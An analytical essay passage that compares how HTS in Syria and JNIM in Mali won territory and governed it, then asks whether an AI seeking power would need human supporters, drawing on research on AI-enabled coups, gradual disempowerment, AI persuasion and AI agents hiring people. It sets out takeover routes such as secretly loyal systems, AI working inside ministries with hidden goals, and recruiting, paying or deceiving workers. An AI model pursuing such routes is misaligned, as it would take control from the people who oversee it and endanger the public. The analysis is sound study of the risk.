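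HTS also turned on rebels who had never belonged to al-Qaeda. In July 2017 it beat Ahrar al-Sham, the largest of them, and gained the main border crossing to Turkey and its customs revenue. By January 2019 it dominated nearly all of the rebel enclave around Idlib, in the north-west. The FLN had fought its Algerian competitors in much the same way, and neither group had a serious rival left when it later faced a weakened government.

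### Idlib's government and the people under it

In November 2017 HTS helped create a civilian administration, the Syrian Salvation Government, with a prime minister and ministries. The new government ran courts, police and local councils, and taxed trade and harvests. HTS kept control of security and major decisions, and a company close to it had a near-monopoly on fuel imports. Foreign donors paid for most of the hospitals and much of the food, so HTS, like the Taliban, got credit for services that cost it little.

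About three million people lived in the enclave by 2024, and more than half of them had fled there from other parts of Syria. Nobody could run a free survey, so it is hard to know how many supported HTS. Most seem to have feared President Bashar al-Assad more than they feared HTS. For a displaced family, the alternatives to Idlib were often Assad's prisons or an illegal crossing into Turkey, so staying was weak evidence that they liked its rulers.

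The evidence of opposition is clearer. In 2016 people in the town of Maarat al-Numan protested against Nusra for months. In February 2024, after a detainee died under torture, crowds across Idlib demanded that Sharaa resign and complained about taxes, monopolies and arbitrary arrests. HTS released many prisoners and reduced some fees, and later broke up protests by force. But the protesters did not take up arms, and hardly anyone wanted Assad's army back. HTS had the minimum that Kalyvas describes, which is a population that does not inform for the other side, but it probably had little support beyond that.

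### Turkish protection

HTS could not have held Idlib alone. Turkey began placing military posts around the enclave in October 2017, under an arrangement with Russia and Iran. Turkey listed HTS as a terrorist organisation in 2018, but it still had reason to prevent an assault on Idlib, which could have added a million refugees to the more than three million Syrians it already housed.

In the winter of 2019–20 the Syrian army, with Russian air support, retook a large part of the enclave, including Maarat al-Numan. On 27 February 2020 an air strike killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers. Turkey responded with drones and artillery that destroyed dozens of Syrian tanks and guns. On 5 March the Russian and Turkish presidents agreed to a ceasefire. Shelling continued, but the front line barely moved for more than four years.

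HTS used the time to open a military college, put its units under a single command and build its own drones. The FLN's border army had also trained in safety, but in Tunisia and Morocco, while HTS had its sanctuary inside the country it wanted to rule, with a population to tax and govern.

### Twelve days in 2024

On 27 November 2024 HTS and allied factions attacked army positions west of Aleppo, Syria's second city. They had apparently planned a limited operation, but the next day they cut the highway to Damascus, and by 30 November they held nearly all of Aleppo. Assad's forces had fought for more than four years before they retook the whole city in 2016.

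The army fought hardest north of Hama, with some help from Russian aircraft, but lost the city on 5 December. By then, former rebels in the south who had made peace with the government in 2018 had taken up arms again. They captured Daraa and reached the edge of Damascus before HTS did. Homs fell on the night of 7 December. Soldiers in the capital took off their uniforms and went home, and Assad flew to Moscow.

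Throughout the offensive, HTS tried to make surrender look safe. It promised soldiers they could leave unharmed, told Christians and other minorities it would protect them, and announced that it was not Russia's enemy. The Taliban had offered garrisons similar terms in 2021.

### Why Assad's army did not hold

Many of Assad's soldiers were conscripts whom the army had kept for years beyond their legal term. The army paid most of them less than $50 a month, often late, and some bribed their officers to let them stay at home. On 4 December, a week after the offensive began and one day before Hama fell, Assad raised the pay of career soldiers by half but gave conscripts no raise.

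The pay had been terrible for years while the front held, but by late 2024 help from abroad had shrunk. Assad had been losing in 2015 until Russian aircraft, Iranian-organised militias and fighters from the Lebanese movement Hezbollah rescued him. Russia had since moved aircraft, air defences and men to its war in Ukraine, and Israeli strikes had killed senior Iranian officers in Syria. In the autumn of 2024 Israel also killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders, and Hezbollah called fighters home to Lebanon. Conscripts outside Aleppo, who could have expected Russian bombers to arrive in 2020, could see that few were coming in 2024. The Afghan army had also lost its foreign air support before it collapsed.

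Goodwin's argument about personal dictators also fits fairly well. Assad's family had ruled for about half a century, and no group of generals could replace him and bargain with the rebels. But the family had survived thirteen years of civil war under the same system, so the system can't explain why the family fell that winter.

HTS's preparation also mattered. If the rebels had been as divided as they were in 2015, they might have taken Aleppo and then fought over it. But HTS had an army that could keep advancing and ministers ready to govern. Two days after Damascus fell, Mohammed al-Bashir, the prime minister of the Salvation Government in Idlib, became caretaker prime minister of Syria.

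### From victory to recognition

Military victory gave HTS control of the ministries but very little money. American sanctions from Assad's time still cut Syria off from most foreign banks and investors. HTS was also on American and United Nations terrorism lists, so companies that did business with the new government took a legal risk. The Islamic State had never escaped this kind of isolation, and the Taliban have escaped only part of it.

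Sharaa became president in January 2025 and met President Donald Trump in Riyadh that May. Trump announced on 13 May that he would lift sanctions, and an executive order formally did so in June, according to VOA's *Syria No Longer Designated State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026), a US government editorial. Reuters' *US revokes foreign terrorist designation for Syria's HTS* (2025) reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, signed a memo dated 23 June revoking HTS's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation. In November the UN Security Council lifted its own sanctions on Sharaa. He visited the White House that month, the first Syrian leader to do so since independence in 1946, according to Güngör's *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list* (2026). Syria also joined the American-led coalition against the Islamic State in November.

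In December 2025 Congress repealed the Caesar Act, a 2019 law that had authorised sanctions on foreign investors in important parts of the Syrian economy. Syria was still on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, where it had been since 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) describes the removal procedure Trump used. The president certifies to Congress that the government has not supported international terrorism in the previous six months and has given assurances that it will not do so in future, then waits 45 days. Because the certification does not cover what a government's leaders did years earlier, the jihadist past of Syria's leaders does not prevent removal.

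Trump notified Congress on 8 July 2026 of the plan to remove Syria from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Rubio (2026), in *Rescission of Syria’s Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, announced on 24 August that he had removed it. On the same day he removed HTS from a second list, of "specially designated global terrorists", where it had remained after he revoked another designation in 2025. For over a year, then, the US government had used a special licence to permit transactions with a government run by members of a group that it still officially classed as terrorist.

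Recognition came quickly because it suited several governments. Sharaa pushed Iran and Hezbollah out of Syria, which the United States, Israel and the Gulf monarchies had wanted for years. Turkey got a friendly neighbour and could hope that refugees would go home. The Taliban had little of comparable value to offer, and they refused to change their treatment of women and girls. Sharaa had also broken with al-Qaeda eight years before he won, and he could cite this to foreign diplomats.

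The United States can reverse a government's removal from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The Congressional Research Service counts six governments that were removed before Syria, and the United States later put two of them, North Korea and Cuba, back on the list.

### Syria two years later

*Two years on*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that recently sent researchers to Syria, describes a government that has friendly relations with many countries but is very short of cash. Its budget deficit was about $1 billion in the first half of 2026. Gulf investors have signed agreements worth tens of billions of dollars but have not carried out many of them, and the World Bank puts the cost of reconstruction at $216 billion. European banks remain wary of transfers to Syria even though sanctions have ended.

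Around 90 percent of Syrians live in poverty. The price of diesel more than doubled between February and September 2026, including a 40 percent rise in one night. Protesters blocked the Aleppo–Damascus highway and stopped oil tankers. The protests reached Idlib, where HTS had ruled for years. The government later reversed part of the increase.

Very few people hold most of the power. ECFR reports that the cabinet has met only a few times, that important bodies answer directly to Sharaa, and that a small circle of HTS loyalists makes many of the decisions. A new parliament met for the first time in July 2026 but does little. The government has largely stopped talking about the election it was expected to hold by 2030. "You don't have enough money to be a Gulf monarchy," one regional observer told ECFR. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed people in Damascus, some of whom presumably want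 more power themselves, but their accounts are strikingly consistent.

Keeping the leadership small and suspicious of outsiders helped in Idlib, where Assad's agents, al-Qaeda and rival rebels were all trying to infiltrate it. The same practice now keeps out skilled Syrians whom the state badly needs.

The government's worst failure has been in protecting minorities. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists attacked security forces on the coast, government-affiliated fighters and armed civilians killed about 1,400 people, most of them Alawites, the minority to which Assad belongs. In July, more than a thousand people died around Suwayda, in the south, in fighting between Druze militias, Bedouin tribes and government forces. Government fighters murdered Druze civilians there. Israel bombed Damascus during the fighting, saying it was protecting the Druze. The government has had more success with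 the Kurdish-led forces in the north-east. According to Nasr, most of their Arab fighters left them, and the government took back the area almost without a fight.

The Islamic State no longer holds territory in Syria, but it still attacks minorities and government troops. HTS has so far turned its victory into a recognised government more successfully than any other jihadist group, but it is much less certain that it can pay for that government.

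### JNIM's courts and taxes

Mali's jihadists had a chance to govern much earlier. In 2012 al-Qaeda's North African branch and its allies helped separatists from the Tuareg minority seize the north, then pushed the separatists aside and ruled with amputations and public executions. French troops drove them out of the towns in 2013. Four jihadist groups merged in 2017 to form JNIM, under the Tuareg leader Iyad Ag Ghali. Army officers took power in Bamako in 2020, sent the French away and hired Russian fighters, first from the Wagner Group and later from the Russian defence ministry's Africa Corps.

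Nasr describes JNIM's rural justice as much milder than jihadist rule in 2012. JNIM had too few men to staff courts, so it relied on traditional Islamic judges, many of whom were not members. Malian courts were absent or did not work, and only JNIM could enforce judgments. When it caught some highway robbers near Timbuktu, it banished them for six months, while the local Islamic State branch cuts off hands and feet for the same crime.

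Nasr has unusually good access to jihadists, and his account may be too close to the one they want to give. He says the public executions have stopped, but in November 2025 jihadists publicly executed a young blogger, Mariam Cissé, in the town of Tonka. allAfrica's *Les jihadistes du Jnim amorcent le blocus de Tonka, près de Tombouctou* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale (RFI), mentions that killing and at least four assassinations there within a year, all of civilians whom JNIM accused of helping the army. Kalyvas expects this kind of selective violence from rebels trying to establish control.

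JNIM collects *zakat*, a religious levy that the Islamic State also imposed. In late November 2026, gunmen shot an imam in his field in the Banamba district, north-east of Bamako. Local sources in allAfrica's *Série d'attaques jihadistes contre l'armée et au domicile de Youssouf Toloba* (2026) said he had refused to pay. JNIM has also forced schools to close. By official count, 2,444 schools across Mali were closed in October 2026, up from 1,300 in 2020.

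JNIM also gets money from gold. GI-TOC's *Coordinated attacks in Mali shift territorial control and realign illicit economies* (2026), from a research group on organised crime, reports that JNIM has consistently taken a share of the revenue of N'Tahaka, the largest gold mine in the north, even when pro-government forces dominated the area. Before 2023, JNIM and its partners won real support from miners by keeping order at the site.

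Killings of civilians by Mali's army and its allies help JNIM recruit. The army said its air strikes on 29 November 2026 killed four terrorists in an abandoned building at Tédié, in central Mali, but several local sources told RFI that the dead were masons working there. Militias allied to the army have massacred civilians of the Fulani, a largely herding people who supply many of JNIM's fighters. Better figures are available for neighbouring Burkina Faso, where JNIM also fights. Human Rights Watch, cited by Nasr, attributed 1,255 of 1,837 civilian deaths there between January 2023 and August 2025 to the Burkinabè army and its militias. Nasr calls this almost three times the jihadists' toll, but it is a little over twice.

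### The fuel blockade and the attacks of April 2026

Mali is landlocked and imports its fuel by road, mainly from Senegal and Ivory Coast. In September 2025 JNIM declared an embargo on fuel imports and began burning tankers. The investigative group Bellingcat had counted more than 130 destroyed tankers by early December, according to The Rio Times' *Mali Gets Nearly 58 Million Litres of Fuel* (2026). Petrol stations in Bamako ran dry, the government closed schools for two weeks, and Western embassies told their citizens to leave. The army gradually organised escorted convoys, and the pressure eased.

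In early 2025, JNIM made a pact with the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), Tuareg separatists it had fought as recently as April 2024. According to Nasr, the FLA accepted Islamic law, the two groups agreed to govern towns jointly with the FLA in the lead, and they set up courts to settle disputes between them. They also shared equipment, including JNIM's bombs. JNIM argued that no foreign state would accept a new country in northern Mali, but that some might tolerate an Islamic government, as they had in Afghanistan and Syria. Most of Syria's recognition came after the pact, so Nasr may be reporting a later version of this argument. If JNIM's leaders believe this argument, HTS's reception in Washington has given other jihadists a reason to seek governments' acceptance.

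On 25 April 2026 the allies attacked at least six places across the country at once. A suicide bomber killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, at his home in Kati, the garrison town next to Bamako. According to Nasr, the attackers had mapped the route with Google Earth. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) points out that Camara had been central to the alliance with Russia. The army and Africa Corps repelled most of the attacks on Bamako and Kati and kept control of the airport.

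The attacks went differently in the north, where the rebels took Kidal, the main Tuareg town, the same day and several camps in the days that followed. GI-TOC says there was little fighting, because soldiers and Russians negotiated their way out or left before the rebels came. Nasr, however, reports that the Russians in Kidal resisted for a while, and that JNIM and the FLA then let them leave without firing on them. JNIM had released two Russian hostages a week earlier, and in its first statement about the attacks it offered Russia good relations if Russia abandoned the government. HTS had sent Moscow much the same message in 2024.

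### How tight was the siege?

On 28 April JNIM announced a total siege of Bamako. Ten days later, GI-TOC wrote that the siege had disrupted the routes into the city and stranded hundreds of vehicles. allAfrica's *JNIM's Blockade Tactics Threaten West Africa's Trade Corridors* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, places the blockade on the western routes, but FDD's Long War Journal had already listed a reported blockade of the road to Sikasso, in the south-east. JNIM had reason to exaggerate the siege and the government to deny it.

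Fuel deliveries are the best available test of the blockade, and they suggest it has many gaps. At their worst, power cuts in Bamako lasted about fifteen hours, for up to three days in a row in some neighbourhoods. By the end of August, residents told RFI that most petrol stations were open and that they had electricity nearly all day. allAfrica's *Carburant et électricité sont disponibles à Bamako* (2026), which carries that report, adds that more than 900 tankers reached the capital under escort on 30 August alone.

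The fuel supply then dropped again. The ministry's figures imply that the whole country received about 3.7 million litres a day in late September and early October, and about 8.3 million a day in mid-November. Nobody has checked these figures, and they leave out fuel that burned on the way. The reserve in November was 32 million litres, less than four days of deliveries at that month's rate. Bamako was never completely cut off for long, but a few weeks of disrupted road deliveries could bring the queues back.

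A partial blockade can also hurt the army without starving the city, because soldiers who escort tankers cannot defend Kidal. Héni Nsaibia, an analyst at the conflict-data organisation ACLED, expected the siege to make the army protect the capital at the expense of other areas.

JNIM has used the same method on many smaller places, with mixed results.

| Place | Blockade began | Position by early December 2026 |
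|---|---|---|
| Road from Bamako to Mourdiah and Nara | July 2024 | JNIM lifted it on 23 June 2026; Nara still ran out of petrol in October |
| Nioro du Sahel, in the west | September 2025 | Dozens of tankers have arrived, after nine months without them |
| Léré, near Mauritania | October 2025 | JNIM lifted it around 1 September 2026, after a month of talks |
| Tonka, near Timbuktu | 28 November 2026 | Continuing |

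allAfrica's *Les jihadistes du Jnim lèvent leur blocus sur la ville de Léré* (2026) describes people in Léré who had run short of almost everything, including food. A town in that position can offer terms, so the threat works roughly as Schelling would expect. In Tonka, JNIM is punishing residents because Malian and Russian troops set up a post at the entrance to the town. The residents did not decide that and cannot easily undo it, which makes the blockade a poor way of winning their obedience. JNIM may mainly want other towns to watch.

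Asharq Al-Awsat's *نهاية شهور من حصار «القاعدة» لمدينة غربي البلاد* reports that officials credit the army with the improvement in Nioro. Petrol there had reached seven or eight dollars a litre.

### Mali in December 2026

The rebels kept the initiative in the north for some months. On 18 July they ambushed a convoy that had left Anéfis for Gao and killed at least 50 soldiers, according to the Timbuktu Institute's *Coordinated JNIM-FLA attacks* (2026). Africa Corps reportedly lost nobody, and the Malian army complained that the two forces had coordinated poorly.

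The government then seems to have recovered Kidal. *Phiến quân JNIM gây thương vong nặng nề cho lính đánh thuê* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha, dates this to 6 October, after heavy bombing, and says that the FLA withdrew to save its men and equipment. A month later, government forces held Kidal, Anéfis and Aguelhok but had not reached the towns near the Algerian border. Soha is a distant source, but the army also reported air strikes near Tessalit in late November, which puts the fighting in about the same place.

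If that account is right, the coalition held its largest gain of April for less than six months. JNIM can still fight almost anywhere. On 30 November it claimed three attacks on army positions, and drones hit the camp at Léré, where the blockade of the townspeople had ended three months earlier.

### What JNIM has and lacks

JNIM has wide rural influence, a steady income and a rough system of justice. Nobody appears to have surveyed its support in the cities, so that is unknown. Before Kidal it had never governed a populated town. On 30 April it called on parties, soldiers, clerics and chiefs to unite against the junta, and some of the civilian opposition has moved closer to it. Oumar Mariko, a Marxist and three-time presidential candidate, crossed into its territory and negotiated the release of four captured soldiers. This looks a little like the alliance between guerrillas and moderates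 that Wickham-Crowley found in Cuba and Nicaragua. But Bamako has not risen against the junta, and people who queue all night for petrol have good reason to blame both sides. The government arrested serving soldiers over the April attacks, which could point to sympathisers in the army, but it arrests so many people that this is weak evidence.

It is not clear that JNIM would need popular support in Bamako. HTS had no organised following in Damascus in November 2024, and it needed only a population that would not fight for Assad. JNIM's more serious problem is that no state is known to protect it as Turkey protected HTS. It takes weapons from army barracks and buys some on the black market. These are enough for ambushes, but it has nothing to keep aircraft away from a town it has captured. Kidal was more exposed to bombing than Idlib was after March 2020.

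JNIM's allies could also leave. The FLA wants independence or at least autonomy for the north, while the Fulani fighters around Bamako and in central Mali joined for other reasons. Nasr notes that by the end of April only the Tuaregs had made a visible political gain, and he thinks the Fulani will need something too. The Islamic State, which beat JNIM around Ménaka in the east, is ready to recruit those who feel cheated. Nasr says many of JNIM's men could join it if JNIM suddenly broke with al-Qaeda. Sharaa took that risk when he broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, but most of his fighters who preferred the Islamic State had already left.

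The Malian army gave up camps in the north but fought for the capital with Russian help. Nsaibia argues that Russian forces have kept the army and the government from collapsing faster. The deployment costs Moscow little because Bamako pays for the troops, and Nasr expects them to stay. The junta may also have an advantage under Goodwin's distinction, because officers who rule as a group could remove their leader, Assimi Goïta, and negotiate, which nobody around Assad could do.

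On this evidence, JNIM looks able to keep Mali's government weak for years but unlikely to take Bamako while the Russians defend it. That judgement could prove wrong. In mid-November 2024, HTS's front line had barely moved for more than four years, and very few people expected the group to be in Damascus by Christmas.

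## Whether an AI would need human supporters and administrators

HTS needed little support in Damascus, but it needed thousands of fighters, a population in Idlib to tax, and officials who could take over the ministries. An AI system trying to take power would start with none of these people, but it might need fewer of them if machines could do some of their work.

Mass support and administration consist of several kinds of work, which are easier to judge separately.

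| Work | What it gave earlier movements | Could an AI do without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Names of spies, warnings of patrols | Largely, where it has access to messages and cameras |
| Paying taxes | Money for weapons and wages | Yes, if it has another income, but someone must accept its money |
| Carrying out orders | Courts, records, payrolls | For most paperwork, but not for work that needs hands |
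| Fighting | Ambushes, garrisons | Only with armed machines, which people still build and repair |
| Producing | Food, fuel, spare parts | Only with much better robots than those of 2026 |
| Accepting its rule | Villagers who did not resist or inform | Not while people are able to interfere |

Acceptance differs from the other five because only the population can give it. Even if machines replace the clerks, villagers still decide whether to leave the rebels alone, so an AI that needs no supporters could still have millions of opponents.

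### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues in detail that rulers could one day do without human followers. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

A paper by Davidson and his co-authors starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running. Because any of these people might refuse, a ruler has to be careful about what he orders. The paper then describes hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and public administration, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. A ruler with such AI could replace people who might refuse with machines that obey only him. He could later replace his closest allies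 too.

Someone using AI to stage a coup would not have to automate the whole army. A few battalions were sometimes enough in past coups, if they could keep other units from intervening. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that replaced those soldiers would not have to be built to uphold the constitution.

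Forethought describes three conditions that would make such a coup more likely. AI systems might openly put one leader's orders above the law. They might be secretly loyal to someone, such as the head of the company that built them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

If Forethought is right, machines would remove a weakness that decided several of the wars in earlier sections. The armies in Mosul, Kabul and Damascus collapsed once their soldiers concluded that the others were about to give up. Robots have no families to return to and need no pay, so they would not desert for those reasons. The personal dictators Goodwin describes had to choose between loyal officers and competent ones, but obedient machines could give a dictator both loyalty and competence.

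But machines can fail all at once for other reasons. Afghanistan's Black Hawk helicopters needed American contractors, no matter how loyal their pilots were. Forethought points out that military systems built by a single company's AI might share software faults, so one fault could disable much of an army.

The argument depends heavily on what people let these systems do. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI follow the law, and recommends that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. It worries that governments would drop such precautions in a war or other emergency. That fear seems reasonable, though generals have their own reasons to object to machines that would replace them.

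Sole access to a powerful model became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to its own staff and selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small group with sole access to such a model might disrupt a government's networks with far fewer people than before, but it would still need people or machines to occupy the ministries afterwards.

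### Starting inside an institution

Almost all of Forethought's scenarios begin with a person who already has power, usually a president, a general or the head of an AI company. Such a person has a budget, buildings and employees who follow orders. He can install machines to replace the employees while they still obey him, and he doesn't need to dismiss them until the machines work.

An AI outside any institution has no employees to install anything. Forethought outlines four ways military AI might be used to overthrow a government, and three work only if the state's own armed forces have already deployed it. The fourth is a rapid, secret build-up of weapons, and in Forethought's examples the people behind it already run a government, an army or a dominant company. These are all coups, and plotters who already command soldiers have a much easier task than insurgents. Evidence that a president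 could use AI to take full control of a country therefore doesn't show that an AI outside the country's institutions could do so.

An AI could also work inside an institution without having authority of its own. A ministry might use it to draft orders and schedule deliveries, and officials would follow its instructions because they believed the minister had approved them. If its goals differed from the minister's, it would have a lot of influence until somebody noticed the difference. After that, it would need people to keep obeying it, or machines that had already replaced them.

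Forethought also considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems whose real goals he has misjudged. The coup might succeed, and the systems might then take power from him. Similarly, Boumediene's army helped Ben Bella into power in Algeria, and Boumediene later overthrew him.

### States that stop depending on citizens

An AI would not need to seize offices that people gave it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in this way even if no AI system ever tried to take power.

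They say states treat their citizens tolerably well partly because of elections and partly because they need their citizens' help. A government needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run its offices, and most must do so voluntarily because it can't supervise everyone. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights.

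Kulveit and colleagues then ask what would happen if AI did most of this work. Governments could tax AI companies instead of workers, whose pay now makes up about 60 percent of American national income. Automated surveillance and weapons would make protests easier to put down, and would leave fewer soldiers who could refuse to fire. AI might also draft and interpret laws until ordinary people could hardly follow them. Citizens would still vote, but a government would lose much less by ignoring them.

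Their closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without needing much from anyone else. The comparison is useful but doesn't prove that accountability would disappear. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil and it still taxes its people heavily. Countries that already have strong institutions may keep them after they stop needing so many workers.

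*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Voters or governments might stop the process once they saw where it was heading. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who held back would lose to competitors who did not, and that companies made rich by AI would lobby against restrictions.

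Competition of this kind is plausible among companies, but rulers often accept inefficiency to stay in control. The dictators Goodwin describes tolerated weak armies because strong ones might have overthrown them. A ruler who doubted an AI's loyalty could reject it for the same reason, however well it worked, but he would be less likely to do so if he wrongly believed it was loyal.

Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, seems to regard gradual changes and deliberate seizures of power as related dangers. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she warned that either could leave a small elite in control. An AI that started outside the state would avoid the hardest step by taking the gradual route, because people would have put it in charge of government offices for their own reasons.

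### Robots in Ukraine and in factories

All of this requires machines that can do physical work, and people have to build those machines, install them and decide to rely on them. The war in Ukraine is some of the best evidence of how far armies had got in using such machines by late 2026. Ukraine has strong reasons to use robots wherever it can, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and aerial drones have made it extremely dangerous to move near the front.

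Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) cites defence ministry figures that ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were simple supply runs. In others, the robots evacuated the wounded, laid or cleared mines, or attacked Russian positions.

Some robots have fought without infantry beside them. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russian soldiers surrendering to ground robots and drones in the summer of 2025. A pilot controlled the machines from several miles away. A Ukrainian commander said it was the first time that robots had taken a position and prisoners without infantry, though this is hard to confirm.

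In late 2025 the Ukrainian army said that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that the robot was remote-controlled and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or more than 20 times in all. Kirichenko concludes that drones can't replace infantry. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist quoted by Kottasová and colleagues, expected ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compared them to tanks without infantry support.

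Robots also get destroyed quickly. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The 4,000 figure is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. If the effect is real, it shows an advantage of having people, because Russia could send soldiers when it ran short of robots, while an AI with only machines would have to wait for more of them.

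Ukraine's robots have therefore reduced the number of soldiers in the most dangerous places, but people still steer and repair the robots and choose their targets. Better software could take over the steering fairly soon, but automating the repairs would probably require much more capable robots.

Civilian robots have a similar limit. Factories have used robotic arms for decades, but most repeat a few movements in a space that people have arranged for them, while a labourer or mechanic faces different conditions every day. When the start-up Andon Labs had an AI system open a shop in San Francisco, the system advertised for human staff because it needed them, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

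Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. At that price, robots would undercut human workers almost everywhere, if they could do the work. Somebody would have to build the factories first, and companies may well do so for profit alone.

### Winning people over

An AI without robots might recruit people instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can out-argue people. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers came from Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions.

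In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

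| Human persuaders | Change produced by the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. In a later round, many of them practised against the AI that had beaten them but still lost.

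The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its replies averaged nearly 300 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were bad at noticing which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

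The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change people's behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversation, they also offered people from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

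Joining an armed movement is a much greater commitment than giving away part of a pound that a researcher has just handed over. A recruit has to keep a secret and risk prison or death, and go on doing both after the conversation ends. The FLN's recruits after Philippeville were also escaping reprisals, and many Taliban fighters served beside relatives who would have noticed if they left. An AI could talk to someone every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Friends, relatives and the police could also talk to that person during that time.

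Being able to contact millions of people would help an AI less than it might seem, because anyone who refused to help could inform on it. The IRA had only about 600 fighters, so the AI could match it by persuading very few of those people. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI asked a million strangers to do something dangerous, and that one in 10,000 agreed while one in 100 reported it. It would gain 100 recruits and be reported 10,000 times. Established insurgents reduce this risk by recruiting through families and by punishing informers in places they control. Punishing informers would be especially hard for an AI that controlled no territory.

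### Paying people

Insurgents also paid people who did not share their beliefs, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) have begun to hire people for ordinary jobs. The best-documented case is a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs gave its agent Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a leased building, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff.

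Fortune (2026) reports that Luna, an AI system, hired two full-time shop workers, and that a similar system at a café advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. Andon Labs is the shop workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna was a fairly lenient manager. For months it gave one worker warnings and extra training but took no action over the contract, and it recommended dismissal only after it was reminded of its own rules. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the company's founders said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

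The evidence from online marketplaces is weaker. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks for people to do. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from it that month. Software had posted 99 of them, and the median offer was $25 per worker. A person can also post through software, so the figures don't show how many listings came from an AI acting on its own. Only 37 were marked completed, and 35 of those listed no hired worker.

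An Ars Technica reporter looked for work on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Semafor reports more than 11,000 advertisements on the site, but it may have counted openings rather than advertisements, since the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected had 12,049 openings in total. Semafor also mentions an AI agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

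These cases show that an AI can get simple physical work done without winning anyone over, but not that it could keep a workforce once a government was trying to stop it. Luna relied on a company that signed the lease and could legally employ people, and RentAHuman relies on payment services and on workers who expect to be paid. Governments can close companies and freeze accounts. Many Afghan soldiers stopped fighting when their pay stopped, and people hired for small errands would have even less reason to keep working unpaid.

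### Production without subjects

In some descriptions of AI takeover, the system does not aim to rule anyone. It might seek computing power or raw materials for its own purposes and treat people only as an obstacle. It would not need courts, schools or popularity, so it would have no reason to do much of what the Taliban's shadow government did.

An AI would still need things that people make. Computers wear out, and replacing them takes mines, chemical plants, chip factories, ships and electricity, and the people who keep all of these working. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a cup of coffee depends on many strangers, from farmers to logistics workers. A computer chip must depend on far more. An AI that killed or drove away these workers before it had machines to replace them would soon run out of spare parts.

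Until then, it would have to pay, deceive or threaten people to keep them working. If it used threats, it would face the same problem as Seuthes, the Thracian ruler in Schelling's example, who needed the villagers back in their houses. It would have to decide who worked where, feed the workers and stop them from sabotaging the machines, which amounts to governing them whether or not it cared about them.

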